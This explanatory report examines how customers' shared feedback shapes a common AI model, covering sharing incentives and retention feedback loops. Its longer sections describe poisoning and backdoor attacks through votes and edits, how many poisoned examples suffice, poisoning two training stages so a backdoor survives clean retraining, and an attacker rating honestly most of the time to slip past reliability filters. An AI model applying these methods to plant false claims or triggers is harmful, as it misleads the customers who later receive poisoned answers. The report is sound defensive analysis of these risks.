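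Companies that refuse to share data often worry about leakage, where a model repeats one customer's confidential text to another. Influence on the model's behaviour is a separate problem, and either can occur without the other. If small developers' ratings teach an agent to delete files without asking, the change can harm a bank that uses the same agent, even if the bank never sees anyone else's code. A model could also memorise a customer's password and otherwise behave exactly as before.

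Kim and Choi's experiment comes close to showing influence without leakage, because the judge passed only numbers to the model. Other kinds of training can cause both influence and leakage. Fine-tuning on a customer's edited email could lead the model to repeat its wording and to write shorter emails for everyone. Reinforcement learning gives the model less customer text to imitate, although the model's own answers may quote something confidential.

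Preventing leaks of customer data therefore doesn't stop customers from influencing the answers others get. If a provider deletes names and account numbers from a conversation before training on it, the model can still learn the customer's preference for bold agents. A bank that opts out keeps its text out of the training data, but other customers' preferences still affect the answers it gets, and it gives up the chance to influence those answers through its own feedback.

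### Skill and values

A provider could reply that feedback from real use mainly improves a model's skill, while the model's values come from a written specification of how it should behave. This is plausible for a lot of coding. Banks and hobbyists both want code that runs, so a habit of writing working code can spread without hurting anyone.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is evidence against a clean division. According to Han and colleagues, training a model to get more hearts mainly changed its personality, making its tone more positive and bubbly, and barely affected the length of its answers. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most aggressively trained one scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes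 penalised justified ones.

A heart is an unusually emotional signal, and Meta chose it partly because it accompanied encouraging answers. Whether a programmer keeps an edit measures skill much more directly, but it can also reflect how the programmer felt about the work. A programmer may accept an agent's work because the code was right, because the agent didn't interrupt with questions, or both. Training on that acceptance rewards everything the agent did in the session, including any risks it took without permission.

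A specification can limit this, but written instructions don't fully cancel what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt that told it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. Providers can also train a model to follow the specification, which should work better than a prompt. Williams and colleagues tried something similar, mixing in general safety data at up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

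The writers of a specification also have to anticipate the habit, and in 2025 they had little reason to mention goblins. The reply is most convincing for skills that a provider can test directly, such as writing code that runs. It is weaker for tone, when to refuse, and how much an agent should do before asking. Customers disagree about these more often, and general rules leave many cases open, so feedback from the customers who share data has more influence on how the model handles them.

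## Incentives to share and the effect of repeated updates

A customer that withholds its data still gets most of the general improvement in the shared model, but gives up influence over how the model develops. Sharing exposes confidential work and may improve the model in ways that help a competitor. Each customer's best choice can therefore depend on what other customers share, and it can change after every update.

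### A sharing game

Suppose a small developer and a bank use the same model, with invented payoffs. When either one shares data, the model improves and both gain 4 points. The model also shifts toward the sharer's preferences, so the sharer gains 1 more point and the other loses 1. When the developer shares, it also loses 1 point from disclosing its data. The bank loses 6 points this way because it has more secrets.

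| | Bank shares | Bank withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares | Developer 7, bank 2 | Developer 4, bank 3 |
| Developer withholds | Developer 3, bank −1 | Developer 0, bank 0 |

The developer does better by sharing and the bank does better by withholding, regardless of what the other does. Together they get 7 points, but they would get 9 if both shared. A discount worth slightly more than 1 point would persuade the bank to share. With thousands of customers, one bank's data would add much less to the general improvement, so the bank would have even less reason to share unless its work was very unusual.

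*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies a more general game in federated learning. Each participant wants the shared model to reach a target accuracy on its own kind of data, while contributing as little data as possible. In a stable equilibrium, everyone reaches their target and nobody could contribute less without missing it. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists if participants can vary their contributions smoothly, their own data always helps them, and small changes in other people's data have limited effects.

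Without those conditions, there may be no stable arrangement. In one of their scenarios, three participants form a circle, and each can contribute one example or none. Each example gives the model the right answers for its contributor and for the next participant in the circle. Two examples are enough for all three, but one of the two contributors is always covered by the other's example and can stop contributing. The participant who relied on the withdrawn example then has to contribute, which lets the other original contributor stop, and the cycle continues.

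Even the best stable arrangement among *k* participants can require about √*k* times as much data as full cooperation. This can happen when one participant has data that would help everyone but can easily meet its own target, so it has no reason to supply more. Blum and colleagues also tested free-riding with four simulated participants who trained a model to recognise handwritten letters. A participant that contributed only 25% of its data still reached its target 94% of the time under a standard training method, but only 45% of the time under a method that required less data from participants who had already met their targets.

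Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, found that when the size of a training set was fixed, a participant's loss fell as more of the data came from that participant. Withholding data therefore hurts a participant even when others supply plenty. They propose that a planner assign each participant an amount of data to contribute and pay it exactly what contributing costs. Under their assumptions, participants then have no reason to misreport what kind of data they have. An AI provider would find this difficult because it would need to know how much each customer's secrets are worth. The free tokens OpenAI gives customers for sharing data depend on their usage tier, not on what sharing costs them.

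In these two models, participants agree on the right answers, so more data from one doesn't make the shared model worse for another. Neither includes anything like the 1-point penalty in the developer and bank example. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) does consider participants who would be poorly served by the shared model. Those with similar data join, while those with very different data stay out and train their own models. A bank that withholds its data from an AI provider, however, usually keeps using the shared model rather than training its own.

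### Exaggerated feedback

A customer who shares can also try to gain influence by overstating its preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that applies easily to the developer and the bank. Suppose the provider can offer either of two agents.

| | Speed | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0 |

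The developer cares only about speed and the bank only about caution. If both are honest, agent A has a total value of 1 and agent B has 0.75, so the provider chooses A. The developer could instead pretend to dislike caution as much as it likes speed, perhaps by clicking thumbs-down whenever an agent asks for confirmation. Agent A would then appear worthless to the developer, and its total would fall to 0.5. The provider would choose B, raising the developer's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reducing the bank's to zero.

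A training method is strategyproof if honest feedback is always a person's best choice, whatever others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single person can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody really cares about. They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* people achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare, which is 1% for 100 people. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, roughly that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter's choice or choose between two fixed options.

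Much better results are possible with some extra assumptions. One method estimates how much each person values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across people instead of the mean. Someone whose value is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. To allow for uncertainty, the method also judges each possible model by the worst estimate consistent with the data. It assumes that people's preferences are linear in known features, that the provider can adjust the average level of each feature independently, and that each person's feedback covers a wide range of possible behaviours. Under these assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more feedback, and with many people the result approaches the best average.

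These are theorems about simplified preferences, and most customers rate far too few answers to meet the last condition. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the people who give feedback represent the population. In the file-deleting example, small developers supplied 89% of the shared data, so a median weighted by the amount of data shared would reflect those developers' preferences even if every sharer were honest.

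### Coordinated groups

One customer among millions usually has too little data to gain much by exaggerating, but a group can agree to act together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a group that supplies a fraction α of the training data. Its members add a signal to their examples, such as an unusual phrase, and always pair it with the answer they want. They succeed when the trained model gives that answer to other inputs containing the signal. The probability of success is at least

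$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi - \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where ξ is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data, Δ is how far the group's answer trails the most common answer there, and ε is how far the model is from a perfect classifier of its training data.

Suppose the model is perfect, Δ has its maximum value of 1, and the signal appears in one ordinary example out of 10,000. A group that supplies 0.1% of the data then succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the signal appears in one example out of 1,000, the formula guarantees the same group almost no success. A small group can therefore teach a model to respond to a rare phrase much more easily than it can change answers to ordinary requests. When opinion on a question is almost evenly split, however, Δ is close to zero, and a fairly small group can change the answer.

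Hardt and colleagues trained a small language model to label résumés with IT skills, using nearly 30,000 real résumés from a platform for freelancers. They simulated a group that altered some of the résumés to influence the model. When the group could change both the résumés and their labels, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. When it could change only the text, it needed a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they learned the planted association more reliably.

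Selective sharing makes such a group more powerful, because α is its fraction of the training data, not of all traffic. In the file-deleting example, the provider could train on 11.2% of interactions. A group that produced 0.1% of all traffic and shared everything would supply about 0.9% of the training data, roughly nine times its share if everyone shared. An attacker who hides the effort gains the same advantage.

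Members of a group can also withhold their data together. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes research on such "data strikes" and notes that collective efforts suffer from free-riding too, since members can benefit without taking part. Different groups can interfere with each other as well. According to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), when several groups act at once, the outcome depends on their sizes and how closely their aims align.

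### When a small imbalance grows

After each update, customers may change how they use the model, whether they share data, or whether they stay, which changes the data the provider has for the next update. Computer scientists study such loops as performative prediction. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. In the original version, a single decision-maker's model affects the data it later learns from. The loop settles if each round shrinks a disturbance and diverges if each round enlarges it.

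Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply this idea to users who leave when a service works badly for them. If group *k* has λ users in one round, the expected number in the next is

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}} = \lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. In each round, the provider retrains the model to minimise the average loss of its current users.

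In the simplest example, one group wants a setting of −1 and the other wants +1. A user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stay. If the groups are equal, the provider chooses 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and nothing changes. If the group that wants +1 becomes 1% larger and the other 1% smaller, the provider moves the setting to 0.01, so a slightly larger fraction of the larger group stays. Once newcomers have arrived, the imbalance is 3/*e* (about 1.10) times what it was. It keeps growing with each update until the model serves almost only one group.

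If users were twice as sensitive to loss, the multiplier would be 5/*e*², or about 0.68, and the imbalance would shrink. Users of both kinds would leave in such large numbers each round that the equal numbers of newcomers would restore the balance. The imbalance keeps growing when users react to the model but enough of them stay to carry it into the next round.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general condition for models with a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. An equal balance between *K* equally served groups is unstable if

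$$S > \frac{K\,(1-\nu)}{|\nu'|},$$

where *S* measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses, and ν′ is how fast retention changes as loss rises. In the example, *S* is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4. If the groups' needs don't conflict, *S* is zero and this kind of instability can't arise. They also simulated two groups that started with the same size and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one group an advantage, and in most runs the other rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

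### Competition between providers

Customers who dislike one model may be able to use another. Dean and colleagues model several providers, each of which retrains on its current users, while each group of users moves toward providers that give it a lower loss. They prove that the total loss of all users never rises, because customers and providers both act to reduce it. In any stable outcome, apart from fragile ties, each group uses a single provider. The proof assumes that each group's loss is a convex function of the model's weights, which is not true of large language models.

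A stable outcome can still be bad. In an example adapted from prior work, three groups want settings of 0, 1 and 5 and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users. If one provider serves the first group and a second provider serves the other two, the second provider will choose about 1.73. No group wants to switch, but the average loss is 1.31. If the first provider served the two large groups and the second served only the small one, the average loss would fall to 0.225, but no series of small self-interested steps leads to that arrangement.

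The guarantee that total loss never rises also depends on providers learning from everyone who uses their models, so it doesn't cover a provider that trains only on data from customers who share it. Dean and colleagues can represent opting out as a move to an alternative that never learns, but customers who don't share keep using a model that continues to learn from other customers' data.

### The three groups after another update

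In the file-deleting example, customers who wanted the agent to act without asking made 36% of requests but supplied 74.6% of the shared data. Suppose an update makes the agent more likely to act without asking, while customers' views on what it should do stay the same. Small developers are pleased and raise their sharing rate from 50% to 60%, while ordinary companies lower theirs from 2% to 1%. Later, some dissatisfied customers leave, and traffic falls from 60 units to 40 for ordinary companies and from 20 to 10 for regulated firms.

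| Stage | Total traffic | Shared traffic | Want the agent to act, all traffic | Want the agent to act, shared data | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 11.2 | 36% | 74.6% | 38.6 |
| After sharing changes | 100 | 12.6 | 36% | 77.6% | 41.6 |
| After customers leave | 70 | 12.4 | 41.4% | 78.4% | 37.0 |

The changes in sharing have only a small effect because small developers already supplied most of the data. As long as 80% of developers want the agent to act, the shared figure can't rise above 80%, however much they share. Departures have a larger effect, raising the true figure from 36% to 41.4%. A provider that surveyed all its remaining customers would therefore find more support for the bold agent than before.

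The gap also ends up smaller than at the start. If every ordinary company and regulated firm left, the shared data would represent the remaining customers perfectly. A provider that measured only this gap could mistake a loss of customers for an improvement in its data. It would also have about 11% more shared traffic than before the update, despite losing 30% of its total traffic.

Other reactions could slow the loop or reverse it. Unhappy sharers may complain more before they leave, which would give their preferences more weight in the next update. A bank that withholds data may also decide that influence now outweighs the drawbacks of sharing. In the sharing game, the bank would start to share if the value it places on influence over the model's direction rose from 1 point to more than 2. Customers whose terms rule out sharing, such as those on ChatGPT Enterprise, don't have that option.

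### Evidence from real users

Hashimoto and colleagues came closest to testing the loop on real people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets, varying the mix of African-American English and Standard American English. They then collected 1,000 responses from paid online workers, who retyped tweets in one of the two dialects with a system's help and said whether they would keep using it. Under ordinary training, the median retention rate for those assigned African-American English was about 70%. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink, because running the full loop would have been too expensive. The workers' stated intentions are evidence about retention, but the study did not observe anyone leaving a service over several updates.

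None of these studies follows customers of a language model as they change their sharing or leave after an update. Dean and colleagues mention language models only as a possible example, with one model attracting creative work and another homework questions. Goetze and colleagues assume that users' data affects how satisfied they are with the model, which in turn affects their willingness to share, and test their method in simulations built on that assumption.

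Real sharing rates would be hard to interpret even if providers published them. They can change for reasons unrelated to satisfaction, as when GitHub switched its default. A company may also keep using a model it dislikes because it has built products around it, or leave one it likes because a competitor is cheaper. A provider could test whether updates drive the loop by randomly assigning customers to different versions of a model and comparing how many in each group later stopped sharing or left.

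## Poisoning through shared feedback

Customers can use the data they share to change what the model tells other people, which security researchers call poisoning. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, by opening an ordinary account, leaving sharing on, and supplying misleading conversations and ratings. A software company might want coding agents to recommend its product, and a fraudster might want chatbots to repeat a false story about a company's shares. Personal accounts suit this because they cost little and share data by default. If a deployer shares its traffic, its end users can also attempt poisoning without an account with the provider.

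### False claims from votes alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could poison a model using only prompts and votes. Because the attacker can't write the model's answers, they have to ask for answers that will sometimes contain a false claim and upvote the ones that do. The researchers simulated this attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, and the rest came from a public set of ordinary preference data. The researchers mostly used KTO, a preference-tuning method that can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

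One false claim was about an invented African animal. When the model had to choose between two statements, it picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a provider that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

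The attack looks much weaker when the model answers in its own words, as it usually does for real users. Asked an open question about the animal or the news, the model went back to its old answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. But when the attack promoted insecure code, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions left out a standard security check after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. That is a problem for coding agents, because their training data already contains plenty of insecure code.

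The training method also matters. With direct preference optimisation, the false claim about the animal appeared in about 11% of two-way choices and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%.

When the false answers were put straight into the training data, as an insider could do, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from voters being unable to write the answers they vote on. A provider that fine-tunes on users' edits gives up some of this protection, because users write the text that the model learns to imitate.

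The researchers simulated the attacker's ratings, used small models, and couldn't test any safeguards that commercial providers may have. When they tried their prompts on GPT-5, it produced the false text about 43% of the time, but they couldn't train it on the resulting votes.

### Why honest data may not drown it out

An attacker's feedback can influence a shared model even when feedback from honest users far outnumbers it. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false story 73% of the time.

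Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

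The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to customers' ratings, because pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where an attacker can write whole documents. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

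Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most honest feedback concerns other things and doesn't push back. This fits the formula from Hardt and colleagues for groups that coordinate openly, where α is the group's fraction of the data and ξ is how often its signal appears in everyone else's. The part that depends on the amount of data is simply

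$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi = \frac{\text{honest examples that contain the signal}}{\text{planted examples}}.$$

Honest examples without the signal cancel out. A million ratings of poems and spreadsheets do nothing to protect an answer about payroll software.

### How selective sharing helps the attacker

Suppose a provider handles 100,000 interactions and may train on 11,200 of them, as in the file-deleting example. An attacker contributes 112 of these, which is about 0.1% of all interactions but 1% of the shared ones. If honest sharers rate 3% of their interactions and the attacker rates every one, honest sharers supply about 333 ratings and the attacker supplies 112, or 25% of all ratings. At the 0.6% rate that Nam and colleagues observed for thumbs clicks, the attacker would supply 63%.

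A large provider has far more traffic than this, but the attacker only has to outweigh honest feedback on the chosen subject. Suppose the provider handles 100 million interactions, and one in a thousand is about a particular payroll program. Honest users again rate 3% of the interactions they share, and the attacker again supplies 112 ratings.

| Sharing rate among users of the program | Honest ratings about it | Attacker's share of ratings about it |
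|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3.6% |
| 11.2% | 336 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 97% |

If the program's users are mostly large companies that keep their data private, 112 ratings are enough to dominate the feedback about it. Those companies would then receive the poisoned answers, even though they had no contact with the attacker. The model's earlier training provides some protection, as it did on the open questions about the invented animal, but it will probably provide less on obscure subjects that the training barely covered.

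### Larger models and later training

Two 2026 studies reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks on models that act as agents succeeded more often as the models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the reverse after fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Both studies poisoned pretraining text rather than feedback, and their models were far smaller than Composer 2, which has a trillion weights.

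*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes an experiment closer to customer feedback. It poisoned 10% of the pairs used for direct preference optimisation to make models criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the planted answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts.

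Later training can suppress a backdoor without making the model safe. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models of up to 8 billion weights to accept harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. A round of preference tuning on clean data then brought the success rate close to zero.

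Poisoning both stages restored the attack. With direct preference optimisation on a small Qwen model, poisoned preferences alone reached full success only when they made up 2% of the pairs. When 0.5% of the earlier refusal examples were also poisoned, 1% was enough. Where training used a separate reward model, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs achieved almost nothing unless the model's fine-tuning data had also been poisoned. With shared feedback, one account can reach both stages, because its edits go into fine-tuning and its votes into preference tuning. A provider that tested the two datasets separately could approve both.

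### Attacks on spam filters

The clearest real cases are older and involve email. Webmail services train their spam filters partly on users' reports of which messages are spam and which are not. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. *Spam or ham?* studied four months of user reports at a large webmail provider, where spammers used bots in hijacked accounts to mark spam as legitimate.

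Spammers had an obvious motive and could check whether an attack had worked by sending another email. Someone attacking a language model usually has to wait for the next version, then question it to see whether anything changed. A five-hour training cycle like Cursor's would shorten that wait considerably.

### Limits on accounts

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional one. With a limit of ten ratings per account, the attacker in the earlier example would need 12 accounts to submit 112 ratings, which is inconvenient but not much of an obstacle. Bursztein also notes that rate limits across the industry have encouraged an active black market in accounts.

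Limits on how much each account can contribute also affect honest customers. A deployer with a million end users may send all their traffic through a single account, so a per-account limit would discard nearly everything it shared. Without a limit, one of those end users could flood the pool under the deployer's name. The provider could set limits per end user instead, but it would have to rely on the deployer to tell end users apart.

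Identity checks, such as asking for a payment card or company registration, make fake accounts more expensive. They don't stop hijacked accounts, which belong to real people who would pass the check. They may also discourage honest people who value their privacy from sharing, making the shared data even less representative.

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns in the ratings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching how fast ratings arrive, whether they come at fixed intervals, and whether one region or block of internet addresses suddenly sends far more top ratings than usual. These checks should catch crude scripts, but they will also flag a class of students trying the same exercise and miss an attacker who submits only a few ratings a day.

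### Judging the rater

A provider can consider everything a user has submitted instead of examining ratings one at a time. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) found that the user-level approach worked better, because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. The study confirmed the result on conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot.

Cai and Li's method for discounting careless users shows how an attacker could get around such a check. Cai and Li assume that a user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

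$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

where μ is how often people in general prefer that model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Suppose μ is 0.7. An attacker judges honestly nine times out of ten, and the tenth time picks whichever answer contains a false claim, which either model is equally likely to have written. The attacker picks the stronger model 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68% of the time, which gives an attentiveness of 0.9. The provider would keep these ratings while discarding those of careful users with unusual tastes, who can score close to 0. Cai and Li designed the method to catch carelessness, not malice, and they do suggest grouping users whose prompts are unusual.

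Comparing several people's ratings of the same answer gives the provider more information. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, used such comparisons to infer which chatbot messages were offensive, and the method remained accurate even when most raters were trolls, provided the trolls were consistent. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses them to estimate each rater's reliability and gives more reliable raters greater influence on the model.

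Customers, however, mostly rate answers to their own questions, which nobody else has seen. To get a second rating, the provider would have to show the customer's conversation to someone else. Some customers would stop sharing their data if they knew, probably starting with those whose work is most confidential.

### Removing honest minorities

Most of these filters treat disagreement as a warning sign. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two sets of ratings in which the original researchers had identified the spammers by other means. In one set, 123 people judged whether chatbot conversations were harmful, and in the other, 207 online workers answered questions about their jobs. The filters often removed people with minority opinions and kept the spammers.

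Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The filters worked best on random clicking, but the few spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which made them less random than honest raters. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answer further from the honest raters' average. In the smaller set, 5% is six people, so removing that many would have left at least 13 of the 19 spammers. These spammers wanted easy money, and an attacker trying to look honest would presumably be even harder to find.

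The problem is worse when sharers are unrepresentative. In the file-deleting example, people who want the agent to ask first are a minority only in the shared data. Suppose an outlier filter removes half of their feedback. Out of 11.2 units of shared traffic, 8.36 favour acting and 2.84 favour asking, and the filter cuts the 2.84 to 1.42. The proportion in favour of acting rises from 74.6% to

$$\frac{8.36}{8.36 + 1.42} \approx 85.5\%.$$

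The filter has pushed the data 11 points further from what customers want, without any attacker. The few ordinary companies that share would be among the most likely to lose influence over the model, since 70% of them want the agent to ask. If the provider instead gave these companies extra weight to correct the skew, it would also magnify the effect of any poisoned examples from accounts posing as companies.

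Some methods try to distinguish groups that disagree for a reason from people who answer badly. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters. In simulations, it recovered the minority's answers even when the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% as spam rose from none to 25%, and some questions had too few minority raters to tell disagreement from spam. A group that rarely shares feedback has the same problem. If banks submitted three honest ratings and an attacker pretending to be a bank submitted 112, the attacker's ratings would look like the consensus among banks.

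Coyne distinguishes between the roles that feedback can play, and whether a provider should discard unusual feedback depends partly on its role. A provider can safely ignore a user who keeps approving code that fails to run, but removing people for an unpopular preference changes whom the model serves.

### Tests, tracing and rollback

A provider can also check the updated model before releasing it. Bursztein suggests running the new version alongside the old one on the same traffic to measure how much its behavior has changed, and requiring it to pass a fixed set of carefully chosen cases. This should catch broad changes, such as an agent that stops asking questions. A false claim about one company or a backdoor with an unknown trigger phrase could easily go unnoticed, because the provider would have to test the right prompt to find it.

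Attackers may be easier to identify after an attack is discovered. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that methods for spotting them during training often failed because honest participants' data varied so much that their contributions looked suspicious too. Given a known bad output, tracing identified the attackers almost perfectly. To do the same, an AI provider would need to keep records linking training examples to accounts, and customers who share reluctantly may want those records deleted.

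After discovering an attack, the provider can go back to an earlier version of the model. If it had updated the model every five hours and took 30 days to discover the attack, it would have to undo 144 updates and lose everything the model had learned from honest users in that time. It could retrain the earlier version without the attacker's data, but it would also have to check the answers the poisoned model had produced. As with ChatGPT's goblins, these might already be in the training data for the next model.

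It would be cheaper for the provider to leave the model in service and hope that honest feedback gradually removes the poison. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. But Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor can seem gone and still make the next attack easier, so the provider would at least have to find and exclude the attacker's other accounts.

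## What a provider can detect about customers who do not share

A provider that is not allowed to train on a customer's conversations still has that customer's billing records and support requests, and it often stores the conversations for a few weeks to look for abuse. Most of this information is collected for other purposes and is little help in judging whether the latest update made the model worse for that customer.

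### What remains visible

Customers can refuse training without refusing storage. Someone who turns off training in Claude still has a chat history on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI doesn't train on data from companies that use its API on standard terms, but it normally keeps their prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse. Zero data retention removes most of that text as well.

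| Information | Customer refuses training only | Customer has zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and usage counts | Visible | Visible |
| Cancellations and support requests | Visible | Visible |
| Prompts and answers | Stored for a limited time, often only for safety checks | Not stored, with narrow exceptions |
| Automated summaries of conversations | Possible if the terms allow it | Possible only if made before the text disappears |
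| Results of the customer's own tests | Visible if the customer sends them | Visible if the customer sends them |

A provider has bills and usage counts for every customer. OpenAI classes these as "system data", along with account details, support requests and output schemas, which are templates that specify the fields a model should fill in. A schema with fields for a claim number and a repair estimate would suggest that the customer processes car insurance claims, but it would not show whether the model gets them right.

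Usage records can also show which version of a model each customer has chosen. OpenAI's API offers dated versions of some models, so a company that dislikes a new version can stay on an old one for as long as OpenAI offers it. If most sharers moved to the new version within a month and most non-sharers didn't, or tried it and went back, the provider would have reason to worry that the new version works less well for non-sharers. Banks are slow to adopt any new software, so the fair comparison is with how quickly the same banks adopted earlier versions.

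Cancellations come late. By the time a bank moves its support assistant to a competitor, the provider may have released several more versions of the model. The bank may also have left over price. Complaints arrive sooner, but only if someone writes in, and one administrator may speak for thousands of employees. If the customer has zero data retention, the provider can't look up the conversation that went wrong, so the customer has to send an example, which its lawyers may not allow.

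Stored conversations contain much more detail, but providers keep them mainly to catch misuse. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven, even if the user has turned training off. The conversations kept longest are therefore a poor sample of ordinary work.

A provider can learn about customers' ordinary work without staff reading it. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses Claude to summarize each conversation without private details, group similar summaries, and title each group. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. To protect people's privacy, the system drops groups that are too small. Anthropic's Economic Index relies on this kind of analysis and includes API traffic that Anthropic doesn't train on by default.

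The same approach could reveal some kinds of drift. For example, a provider could compare how often people at insurance companies tell the model that it misunderstood them before and after an update. But it would miss failures in automated systems that never write back, and in code that looked fine in the conversation but failed the next day. The rule against small groups would also hide rare uses, such as maintaining one insurer's old COBOL programs.

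A customer's own tests can fill some of these gaps. Many companies keep a set of test cases from their own work and run them on each new model. OpenAI receives the tests themselves through its evaluation-sharing scheme and may use them to measure model quality. The scheme excludes zero-retention accounts. An insurer could instead run its tests privately and send OpenAI only the result, such as 940 of 1,000 cases passed on the old version and 905 on the new one. OpenAI would learn that the new version did worse on those tests, but would need the insurer's help to find out what had gone wrong.

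### What zero data retention removes

OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention both keep prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but only zero data retention also stops the main text endpoints from storing conversations. Some features, such as file uploads, still store data, and OpenAI keeps images for human review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

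On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability. Organisations with zero retention, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, could keep it on older models but had to turn storage on to use the new ones. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

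Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a filter that discards each request immediately can't detect the pattern. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

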